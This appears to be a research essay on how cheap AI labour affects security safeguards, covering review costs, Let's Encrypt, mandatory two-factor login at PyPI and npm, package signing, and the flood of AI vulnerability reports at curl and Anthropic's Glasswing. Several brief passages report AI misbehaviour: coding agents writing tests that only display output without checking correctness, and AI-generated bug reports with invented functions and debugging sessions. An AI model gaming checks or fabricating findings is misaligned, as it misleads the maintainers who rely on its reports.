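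In their model, Catalini and colleagues count work as verification only if nobody has managed to measure it. When a unit test replaces part of a human check, they reclassify that part as execution, so verification stays scarce partly by definition. A firm cares instead about how many hours of human review each safeguard needs and whether that number falls.

### Is the cost of a review fixed?

One practitioner interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manual review takes three to four times as long as the AI generation it follows. Faster generation would raise that ratio even if review time stayed the same.

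Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted code is no harder for other people to work with. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. AI assistance cut the median time for a task by about 31 percent. When other developers later extended the code without AI, they took about as long as a comparison group did with ordinary code. Extending code differs from reviewing it for security, but both require understanding what somebody else wrote.

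Reviewers can also handle more work than the 10-safeguard example allows. In May 2026, GitHub published 1,560 reviewed security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities). According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), that was more than five times its usual monthly output, although reviews took longer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the vendor Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes), while review time rose by 91 percent and bug counts by 9 percent. The reviewers may have worked more efficiently, worked longer or looked less closely, but the totals don't show which.

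Batching is one way to reduce review time. If the team builds all its permission policies from one template, its reviewers can spend 10 hours on the template, then one hour on each policy's departures from it. With 100 reviewing hours, they can approve 90 policies in the first week instead of 10, and the builders need only 360 hours to write them. But an error in the template goes into all 90 policies.

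Checking a random sample is a good way to measure the quality of many similar, low-stakes items, but a poor way to prevent a single disaster. If 5 percent of a large set of rules are faulty, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad rule, and the team would then know to look further. But if only one rule in a set of 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of the same size has only a 6 percent chance of including it.

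Automatic checks can remove bad work before a person sees it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a system at Meta that generates tests and keeps only those that pass such checks. In an evaluation on Instagram, 75 percent of the generated tests built correctly, 57 percent passed reliably and 25 percent covered code that existing tests had missed. In separate trials across Meta, engineers accepted 73 percent of the system's recommendations. At those rates, engineers would read 25 of every 100 generated tests and accept about 18.

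More tests don't always mean better checking, though. Bhati also reports a study by Chen and colleagues of the tests coding agents wrote while fixing software problems. The agents wrote tests about as often when they failed to fix the problem as when they succeeded, and many of the tests only displayed what the program was doing instead of checking that it was right.

Bhati recommends matching review to risk, so that a change to documentation gets far less scrutiny than one that could break a critical system. Total review time can then fall even if carefully reviewing a dangerous change takes as long as before. How a tool presents its work also matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking AI output when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious.

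### A $315 scan and $128,000 of triage

Review can remain expensive even when building becomes much cheaper. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, an undated page from a vendor of runtime monitoring, describes an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings. At an assumed 30 minutes per finding and $72 an hour, sorting them would take one engineer nearly a year and cost about $128,000.

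This figure is an estimate by Contrast, which sells an alternative to such scans. Contrast multiplied the number of findings by an assumed time per finding instead of measuring how long engineers took. It also acknowledges that many findings aren't worth triaging. By the same arithmetic, triaging only the 1,000 findings labeled high-severity would cost $36,000. But relying on those labels is risky, because the basic scanner gave very different severity ratings to code that did the same thing.

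A more careful scan can replace some of the human work. Contrast also tried a system of specialized agents that traced how data moved through the program. Based on a partial run, it estimated that scanning the large application this way would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees and $65,000 to $150,000 in total. Contrast concludes that smarter AI only moves the cost from triage to fees.

In its smaller experiment, however, spending more on computation saved money on review, at least for the 50,000-line program it tested. The basic scan cost $3 and returned 36 findings, while the specialized agents cost $50 and returned 8. At Contrast's price of $36 to triage each finding, fees and triage total about $1,300 for the basic scan and $340 for the specialized agents. The agents also caught the two clearest real flaws, both of which the basic scan missed.

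That saving could grow as computation gets cheaper. If fees fell 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye found for fixed levels of benchmark performance, the careful scan of the large application would cost $3,300 to $8,200. The other work would still cost about $22,000 to $43,000. Review would still be the larger part of the bill, but the total would be far below $128,000.

### When nobody reviews

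The team from the first example could instead skip review and deploy all 100 safeguards. Suppose 80 of them work and 20 don't. If each working safeguard prevents one unit of damage and each faulty one causes h units, the team prevents a net 80 − 20h units of damage. With full review it prevents 10, assuming all 10 approved safeguards work. Skipping review therefore gives more protection as long as h is below 3.5.

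For a fuzzing harness, h is close to zero, since a broken harness wastes computing time and finds nothing. But h is much higher for a monitor that misses attacks if the firm trusts it enough to cancel a yearly inspection, or for an access rule that blocks customers' payments. The 80 percent success rate may also be too high. Bhati cites a study of 6,000 sessions with coding agents in which only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in users' commits. The study also found more vulnerabilities in agent-written code than in human-written code.

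A team can reduce h without reviewing every line. If it first runs new access rules in logging mode, it can see which ones would block payments, so reviewers can use their 100 hours to look for excess permissions.

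## Did people adopt earlier safeguards once they were free?

Several safeguards became free years before AI agents could build them. Website owners could get encryption certificates, and programmers could protect their accounts and sign their packages. Adoption depended heavily on whether a safeguard was only free, also installed itself, was on by default, or was required. Being free was not enough to get nearly everyone to adopt them, which suggests that price was not the main obstacle.

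### Let's Encrypt

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody on the network between them can read or alter it. To use HTTPS, the website needs a certificate, a signed file that ties its name to its encryption key. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2015, the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019).

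Certificates also took work. An administrator had to generate a key, write a request, prove control of the domain name, pay, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45 percent of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About 20 percent of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

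Free certificates were not enough to get most web traffic encrypted. From 2011, a certificate authority called StartCom gave them away for non-commercial use, though it charged to cancel them. In 2015, 55 to 70 percent of page loads still had no encryption.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed both the price and the work of getting a certificate. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt gives it a task that only someone in control of the site should be able to do, such as putting a particular file at a particular address on the site. If the program succeeds, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, and the program installs it and later renews it. Both sides of the process are automated. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage automation, since few people want to renew them by hand every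 quarter.

Let's Encrypt automates nearly all of the five stages of making a safeguard. Little needs to be specified because every site needs much the same certificate, and a computer can check who controls a domain name. Maintenance improved too. Among the million most popular sites, 2.2 percent of those using Let's Encrypt had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9 percent of all HTTPS sites.

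Aas and colleagues argue that giving certificates away and automating their issuance depended on each other. An authority that paid people to check requests could not have given away 538 million certificates in just over three years. Let's Encrypt, which had 13 staff in 2019 and spent about $3 million in 2018, did so. A company hosting millions of sites would also have found automation much less useful if it had to pay for each certificate.

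By 2019, 72 to 95 percent of page loads used HTTPS, roughly double the share in 2015. But Let's Encrypt certificates protected only 3.6 percent of the new secure connections made by users of Firefox Beta, a test version of the browser. Popular sites get most of the traffic, and they mostly kept using other certificate authorities. If Let's Encrypt's share of page loads was similar, its free certificates directly account for less than a tenth of the rise in HTTPS use.

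They account for far more of the rise in encrypted sites. In early 2019, Let's Encrypt covered 58 percent of the active site names that had certificates in public logs, and most of the sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS. That fits the investment model, in which owners leave small systems unprotected until the price of protection falls below the expected loss. The expected loss on a hobbyist's blog didn't justify spending $178 and an afternoon on a certificate.

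### What else pushed websites to encrypt

Aas and colleagues also tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to 2019. Their counts make it possible to see when sites switched:

| Period | Unencrypted at the start | Unencrypted at the end | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2017 | 56,280 | 48,511 | 14% |
| February 2017 to January 2018 | 48,511 | 30,115 | 38% |
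| January 2018 to January 2019 | 30,115 | 20,362 | 32% |

Certificates from Let's Encrypt were free throughout, so price alone can't explain why sites switched to HTTPS much faster from 2017. Browser warnings fit the timing better. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Google had also ranked HTTPS pages slightly higher in search results since 2014, which may have helped but started too early to explain a jump in 2017.

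Hosting companies were also switching on certificates for all their customers, who didn't have to decide anything. The company behind Bluehost and HostGator alone accounted for 27 percent of the reachable site names with Let's Encrypt certificates, and the largest hosts that did this automatically accounted for 34 percent together. Defaults in server software had a similar effect. Nearly every site that ran Caddy, a web server that obtains certificates by itself, used Let's Encrypt, compared with 46 percent of sites on Apache, an older server that leaves the choice to its operator.

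These causes are hard to separate because the free certificates probably made the others possible. Certificates for the nearly 34 million sites at that hosting company would have cost about $2.3 billion a year at $69 each, the lowest list price among the big authorities. Browser makers would also have found it harder to warn visitors away from small sites whose owners could not afford encryption. So the fall in price probably contributed more than the 3.6 percent of connections suggests, but much of its effect depended on hosts and browser makers acting on it.

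A free safeguard can also go unused if other people have to act first. In 2012, engineers published DANE, an alternative way of authenticating websites. No major browser supported it, so websites had no reason to adopt it, and browser makers had no reason to support something that websites didn't use. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by issuing ordinary certificates, which browsers already accepted.

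However, encryption protects against only some attacks. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, now also use HTTPS. It doesn't stop the people running those sites from reading the passwords that visitors enter.

### Two-factor login when it was free and optional

Two-factor login requires proof of identity besides a password, usually a code from a phone app or a tap on a hardware key. It matters at package registries, the sites where programmers download other people's code, because an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can send malicious code to everyone who installs that maintainer's package. Two of the largest registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python.

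The apps were free, but few people used them. Seven years after Google introduced two-factor login for Gmail, less than 10 percent of active accounts had it switched on, as Rashid (2022) notes in *GitHub to Developers*. GitHub, which also owns npm, had offered two-factor login since 2013. In May 2022, 16.5 percent of active GitHub users and 6.44 percent of npm users had enabled it, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*.

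Even when a second authentication factor is free, users still have to set it up, use it, and avoid losing it. For package maintainers there is also an externality, since much of the benefit goes to the people who install their code.

In July 2022, PyPI announced that it would later require two-factor login for maintainers of "critical" projects, the top 1 percent by downloads. To make two-factor login more attractive, it offered many of them free hardware keys. Google paid for 4,000 keys, and each eligible maintainer could claim two. The offer was limited to maintainers in 11 countries who had not already enabled two-factor login.

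Dustin Ingram, one of PyPI's administrators, said on Talk Python's *Python Packaging and PyPI in 2022* (2022) that maintainers had claimed just over 500 keys by August 11. About 8,400 people maintained critical projects, though many would not have qualified for the offer. Meanwhile, the number of PyPI users with two-factor login had risen from about 27,000 to almost 30,000. The keys could account for at most about a sixth of that rise if each went to a different person, and about a twelfth if everyone took two. Most of the other new two-factor users probably responded to the coming requirement and the publicity around it, and used a free app or a key they already owned.

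The announcement also annoyed people, some of whom saw it as the first of many demands or as unpaid work for large companies' benefit. The maintainer of the atomicwrites package deleted it and uploaded it again to remove its "critical" label, which came back within a day. The deletion also removed the old versions, which broke software that relied on them, and a PyPI administrator spent almost an hour restoring them.

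### Two-factor login when it became compulsory

Ingram would have liked every PyPI user to have two-factor login, but said there was no chance the volunteers could cope. People lose their phones and keys, and someone then has to check by hand that whoever asks to get back in owns the account. An administrator who skips that check gives attackers an easy way around the second factor. PyPI's software already supported two-factor login for any user, so the bottleneck was support staff.

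Donors led by Amazon Web Services helped relieve it by paying for a full-time security engineer, Mike Fiedler, who took on extending two-factor login to every account. Fiedler (2024) recounts in *2FA Required for PyPI* that PyPI prepared users with blog posts, podcasts and emails before the requirement took effect on January 1, 2024.

By August 2024, more than 140,000 users had enabled two-factor authentication, nearly five times as many as during the giveaway, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). About 80 percent of the people who had logged in since January had it. Most of PyPI's roughly 850,000 accounts still did not, but their owners could not publish or change anything until they enrolled. PyPI also invalidated the email addresses on those accounts so that attackers could not use them to reset passwords.

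GitHub had a similar experience on a larger scale. *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (GitHub, 2024) reports that nearly 95 percent of the contributors GitHub told in 2023 to enable two-factor login did so. The number of active contributors with two-factor login, including those not yet subject to the rule, rose by 54 percent.

GitHub also reduced the support work that had worried Ingram. It redesigned the enrollment process and asked users to check their settings after 28 days, which helped a quarter of them fix a faulty or lost second factor before it locked them out. It then automated much of the vetting of recovery requests. Requests that needed substantial human work fell by 54 percent, even as far more people used two-factor login. This is good evidence that engineering can help a limited support staff serve more users, though GitHub, unlike PyPI in 2022, had engineers available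 to do it.

GitHub introduced the requirement at npm in stages. It applied first to maintainers of the 100 packages that the most other packages depend on, in February 2022, then to the top 500 in May, and later to any package with more than a million weekly downloads or 500 dependents. Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022) reports that, according to a GitHub product manager, about 88 percent of the top-100 maintainers had complied by early May. Maintainers of popular packages were probably already more careful than the average npm user, so the rule may not explain the whole difference between 88 and 6.44 percent.

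npm also left a gap in the requirement by letting maintainers create access tokens that skip the second factor, because automated build systems can't tap a hardware key. Anyone who steals such a token can use it without a phone or key, a weakness that a count of two-factor enrollment would not show. According to the survey *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026), npm stopped accepting these tokens for changes to account settings and permissions in August 2026, but still accepted them for publishing packages.

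The same survey covers 25 registries, and only PyPI and NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, required two-factor login from every user. Some of the others could add the requirement with little work. For example, people log in to crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, through GitHub, which can report whether an account has a second factor, so refusing accounts without one should take very little code. The crates.io maintainers have discussed this but haven't done it. An AI agent could write the check in minutes, but the maintainers would still have to decide whether to turn away programmers who fail it.

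Hackage, Haskell's package registry, looks more like a case of missing labor. Somebody requested two-factor login in November 2023 and a volunteer offered to build it, but Hackage still lacked it in August 2026. Cheap engineering could plausibly fix that, but almost three years passed without it, even though coding agents were widely available for the last part of that time.

### Free tools for open-source projects

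Open-source maintainers have many other free safeguards to choose from. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a program called Scorecard that checks a code repository for recommended practices. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) reports the results for packages on npm and PyPI:

| Problem found in the repository | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lack code review | 69% | 65% |
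| Project is not actively maintained | 86% | 76% |
| Automated workflows have write access | 15.6% | 28.2% |
| No valid license | 30% | 12% |

The most common problems take people's time to fix. A project needs a maintainer and usually a second person to review code, and no free tool supplies either. Excess write access is less common, and a few lines of configuration usually remove it. But its rate partly reflects how many projects have automated workflows at all, so it doesn't prove that maintainers keep up with the easy jobs. Many apparently don't, since 30 percent of npm packages had no license. Adding one is free and takes a minute or two, and companies can't legally use the code without it.

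Package signing is a better test of what changes people's behavior, because registries differ widely in how they have treated it. A maintainer who signs a package attaches a cryptographic code made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the package came from the maintainer and hasn't been altered. Signing software is free, but in 2016 only about 4 percent of PyPI projects listed a signature.

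Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared registries with different policies and tools. They measured how many packages had signatures and what share of the signatures were sound:

| Registry | Contents | Approach to signing | Sound signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | De-emphasized | 50.2% |
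| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 100% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | No position | 20.2% |

Nearly everyone signed at Maven because it was required, but almost a third of the signatures had faults, such as an expired key or a public key that nobody could find, so a count of all signatures would have overstated the number of valid ones by nearly half. At PyPI, signing fell after the registry stopped encouraging it. Docker Hub's tool, which stores and manages keys for maintainers, made the signatures reliable, but Schorlemmer and colleagues found no matching effect on how many people signed.

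Maintainers showed no visible increase in signing after news of major attacks or after new government and industry standards recommended it. This is evidence against the idea that they skipped signing because they hadn't heard of the danger. Once maintainers had signed a package for the first time, they usually kept signing, which suggests that the effort of learning and setup had deterred many of them.

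Because the comparison isn't randomized, it depends on maintainers behaving similarly at all four registries, and someone who publishes AI models may differ from someone who publishes Java libraries for banks. The change within PyPI over time is less open to that objection and supports the same conclusion.

### Paying maintainers to pay attention

GitHub has also tried paying people to use safeguards that were already free. Its Secure Open Source Fund gives each selected project $10,000, three weeks of security training, and access to GitHub's experts for a year. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* explains that projects receive $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each security check-in, after 6 and 12 months. Two-fifths of the money therefore depends on keeping up with the program after the training ends.

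Sixty-seven projects took part in the third session, which finished before April 2026. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* reports that about 66 of them ended with GitHub's core security features switched on. The maintainers of SciPy, a widely used scientific library, said the program took them from no security scans to scanning every line of code on every change. CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, had been free for public repositories for years.

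The 138 projects in the first three sessions had also issued 191 public vulnerability records and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords left in code. In the last six months of that period, maintainers fixed more than 500 problems CodeQL had flagged. These figures are more useful than the count of enabled features because they show that people acted on what the tools found.

These results don't show how much of the adoption the fund caused. The projects applied for the program and GitHub chose among them, so they probably cared more about security than most. GitHub did not publish how many already had the features switched on, and it had no comparison group. It could measure the fund's effect fairly cheaply by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants and checking a year later on those it didn't choose. Without that, the 99 percent rate isn't comparable to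 the 6.44 percent of npm users who chose two-factor login on their own.

The fund also combines money, training, three weeks set aside for the work, and a deadline, any one of which might be what a maintainer needs. AI agents can replace some of the training by explaining a tool and setting it up, but they can't give a volunteer with a day job a reason to put security first for three weeks.

### How cheap AI labor compares

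AI agents most resemble Let's Encrypt where a safeguard is standard and a computer can check the result, as with package signing. An agent can generate the keys, publish the public one, add signing to the release process, and check that the signature on a fresh download verifies. That would remove the setup work that seems to stop people from starting, and should prevent many of the faults that Schorlemmer and colleagues found at Maven. Since maintainers who start signing tend to continue, even using an agent briefly could have a lasting effect.

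Let's Encrypt could issue certificates without human involvement because control of a domain name is easy to test. A payment service's permission policy can't be checked that way, since there is no comparable test for whether the refund job should be able to change old ledger lines. Agents can still make the policy much less work to write, but a firm that adopts it without review may end up like the Maven users whose packages carried signatures that nobody could verify.

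The low uptake of free two-factor login also suggests that safeguards may go unused if agents merely make them available, because someone still has to ask for them. A maintainer who never looked at a free scanner may never tell an agent to install one. Companies that sell coding agents could change this by having the agents set up scanning and narrow permissions by default in every new project, as the hosting companies did with certificates. Customers would then get the safeguards without having to think about them.

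Agents could also make requirements easier to impose. If an agent can set up signing in five minutes, a registry that requires signatures adds less work for volunteers. The registry still has to help people who get stuck, and PyPI's experience suggests that this can determine whether a requirement is feasible at all. GitHub's automated recovery checks show that engineering can help with this support work too.

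A few safeguards work partly because they require human effort. Since May 2026, npm has let maintainers hold a new version in a waiting area, where nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. An agent can prepare and upload the release, but the maintainer still has to review it. If the agent could also supply the second factor, an attacker who hijacked the agent could publish anything.

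## What happened when finding software flaws became cheap?

Maintainers could ignore a free scanner or leave two-factor login off, but they had less choice in 2026, when strangers used AI tools to search their code for vulnerabilities and sent them the results. Finding a flaw now took little work, but someone still had to read each report, decide whether it was right and fix the code. Two of the fullest records of what followed come from curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, and from Anthropic's scans of open-source software.

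### Security reports at curl

curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps 30 billion installations in all. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and writes about it often. In September 2025, the project was getting three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Each assessment took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. Most reports didn't describe a real security problem.

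At the time, curl paid a bounty for valid reports, and language models had made it easy to write invalid ones. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes an invalid report that blamed a function that didn't exist for a crash that never happened, and included a made-up debugging session. On February 1, 2026, curl ended the bounty and stopped using HackerOne to receive reports. Fewer reports came in at first, though Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026 mentions false AI reports in the new inbox too.

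When curl returned to HackerOne in March, the reports were much better. They arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that between 15 and 16 percent were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many of the rest described genuine bugs that did not affect security.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted the money. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better models probably explain most of the improvement. On one benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, language models improved from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

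Good reports also took longer to handle than bad ones. For a real vulnerability, someone has to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and keep in touch with the person who reported it. In October, Stenberg put the time at "hours to days per issue", though the fix itself was usually quick once the team had confirmed the flaw. According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), more than one report was arriving every day by late May, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all day on them.

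Seven reports a week take 28 hours of work if each takes four hours on average, and 112 hours if each takes two working days. For several days in October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026. Even at four hours each, those reports would take 40 hours of work a day.

Curl didn't receive enough money to hire more staff. In *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, Stenberg thanked two recent sponsors that each gave $1,000 a month. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for triage, each sponsorship would pay for about 14 hours a month. The maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, but kept supporting paying customers. Stenberg thought this might persuade worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did, according to his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026). During the pause, the maintainers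 rested, reviewed pending code changes, and worked on neglected parts of curl and its documentation.

Some of the reports were valuable enough to justify a lot of work. On September 15, an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. An attack would have needed an unlikely combination of conditions, but the curl project still rated the flaw as high severity, the first to get that rating since October 2023, and moved its next release forward by two weeks.

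Since October 26, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Anyone can now help assess them, but attackers also have more time to exploit them before curl releases a fixed version. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that risk because the maintainers could not keep up with the reports. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

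After the September report, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. On November 5, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one delivery. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix. Ordinary bugs made up 80 percent of the findings, compared with about 43 percent of the reports curl had received earlier in the year.

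Two earlier scans had similar results. In May, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model produced five findings. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues.

| Scan of curl | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

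In total, curl's maintainers confirmed 7 of 72 findings, about one in ten. Other projects might confirm more, because curl's code is unusually well tested and its maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

The year's reports still led to many repairs. By mid-November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. It expected to publish more CVEs (entries in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities) in the first half of the year than in the previous three years combined.

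### Anthropic's count of candidates, reports and fixes

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release because of the damage attackers could do with it. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published running totals:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
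| Reviewed by outside security firms | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May totals come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), and an Openwall mailing-list post (2026) that quotes Anthropic's dashboard. The figure of 1,900 follows from the number confirmed and the 90.8 percent confirmation rate at the time. The November totals come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

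The May column counts 23,019 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws that Mythos produced, before anyone has checked them. It therefore doesn't show that maintainers fixed 97 of 23,019 vulnerabilities. The outside firms mostly reviewed candidates that Mythos had rated high or critical severity, which made up about nine-tenths of those reviewed but 27 percent of all candidates. We can therefore infer little from the 90.8 percent confirmation rate about the 21,000 others, most of which Mythos rated less serious.

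Most of the reported flaws didn't come from the confirmed ones, because some maintainers asked for findings straight away and 1,129 of the 1,596 reports went out without outside review. At most 467 reports could have come from the 1,726 confirmed findings. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic also had a backlog of confirmed flaws it hadn't yet reported.

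The number of patches was low partly because the program was young. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic also had to search for fixes that maintainers had released without announcing them, and probably missed some. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

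By November, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported flaws, up from 6 percent in May. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Both trends are approximate because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in the November update (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

Anthropic still describes human triage as the bottleneck. As of October, it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. OSS Scanner relieves Anthropic's reviewers by sending findings directly to maintainers who agree to check them. But this shifts the work to people who may have even less time for it, as the curl project found.

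### Did fixes stall?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, is the best-known criticism of these results. It uses Anthropic's public disclosure ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On November 2, the ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 after excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Of those 5,276, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 had gone to maintainers but weren't marked fixed, and 193 had yet to be reported. VulnCheck also found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since its September review, while Anthropic's total findings had grown by nearly 12,000.

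Anthropic's dashboard shows an increase of 208 patched flaws rather than 15, from 421 at the time of the September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), to 629 in November. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The ledger gives details in stages as each finding moves through disclosure, so its "fixed" label may lag behind. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared the two sets of figures, also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement. Fixes evidently didn't stall, but VulnCheck is right that maintainers are far behind, with thousands of reports outstanding.

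VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's 94.2 percent "true positive rate", because so many findings were duplicates or were withdrawn. Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the magazine published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's definitions partly address the objection, since the rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and deliberately includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers won't fix.

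The figures from curl suggest that Anthropic and its critics also disagree because a scanner can find a real problem that isn't a vulnerability. Of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner, 41 (91 percent) identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's rate, but curl considered only 11 percent of the 45 to be vulnerabilities. Whether code is dangerous depends on how people use it, and Stenberg found that many AI reports described combinations of options that no real application would use.

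Severity ratings show a similar gap. Of the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. When nearly every finding is rated high or critical, the rating no longer helps maintainers decide what to read first.

Some finders do more of the checking themselves. The security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI tools and its own engineers. Its work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person had found in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the skilled people behind the findings and has only praise for the arrangement. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. In both examples, the finder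 did much of the triage instead of leaving it to the maintainers, though neither is a controlled comparison.

### Vendors that fix their own code

Companies that searched their own software fixed large numbers of flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Microsoft fixed a near-record 167 flaws in spring 2026. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026).

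Firefox is open source too, so open source itself isn't the obstacle. One difference is that Mozilla and Microsoft pay engineers to do security work and can move them from other projects when the number of findings rises. curl has a few people whose customers pay for their time, and many projects have only volunteers. Microsoft also has a reason to pay for repairs, because its own products suffer if it leaves them vulnerable. Thousands of companies build curl into their products, and each can hope that another will pay, as in Varian's total-effort case.

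A vendor scanning its own code can also control the pace by fixing the flaws in one component before scanning the next. Its engineers know how the product is used, and they don't have to negotiate disclosure with an outside researcher. Anthropic reported in its May update that business customers had used its security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said this was faster than in open-source software largely because these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

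Control over releases also matters after a flaw is fixed. Firefox and Windows can update themselves on most of their users' computers. curl's maintainers can publish a new version, but they can't install it in other companies' products. Stenberg describes meeting with a large American power company that had found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows machines and wanted help replacing it. He couldn't help because an unidentified application had installed the copy, and only that application's developer could safely update it.

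These comparisons don't show how much each advantage matters. Microsoft has far more code than curl, and neither company's total shows how many candidates its engineers rejected or left for later. The open-source totals also omit most of Glasswing's work inside companies, so they cover the part of the program where fixing is probably hardest. Despite its small team, curl fixed its worst flaw of the year within a month of hearing about it, and assessing many minor reports was the larger burden.

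### Fixes are not the same as protection

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published between January 1 and November 9, 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent, the number exploited still grows with the total. Attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. That increase doesn't prove that software became less safe, because researchers may have cataloged flaws that attackers would have used anyway. Also, some flaws published late in the year will only be exploited later.

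The number of findings is a poor measure of protection because it mostly reflects how hard people look for flaws. A project that nobody scans has no findings, however many flaws its code contains. A high count can mean that the software has many flaws, that the scanner is good, or that several people ran the same tool and reported the same bug.

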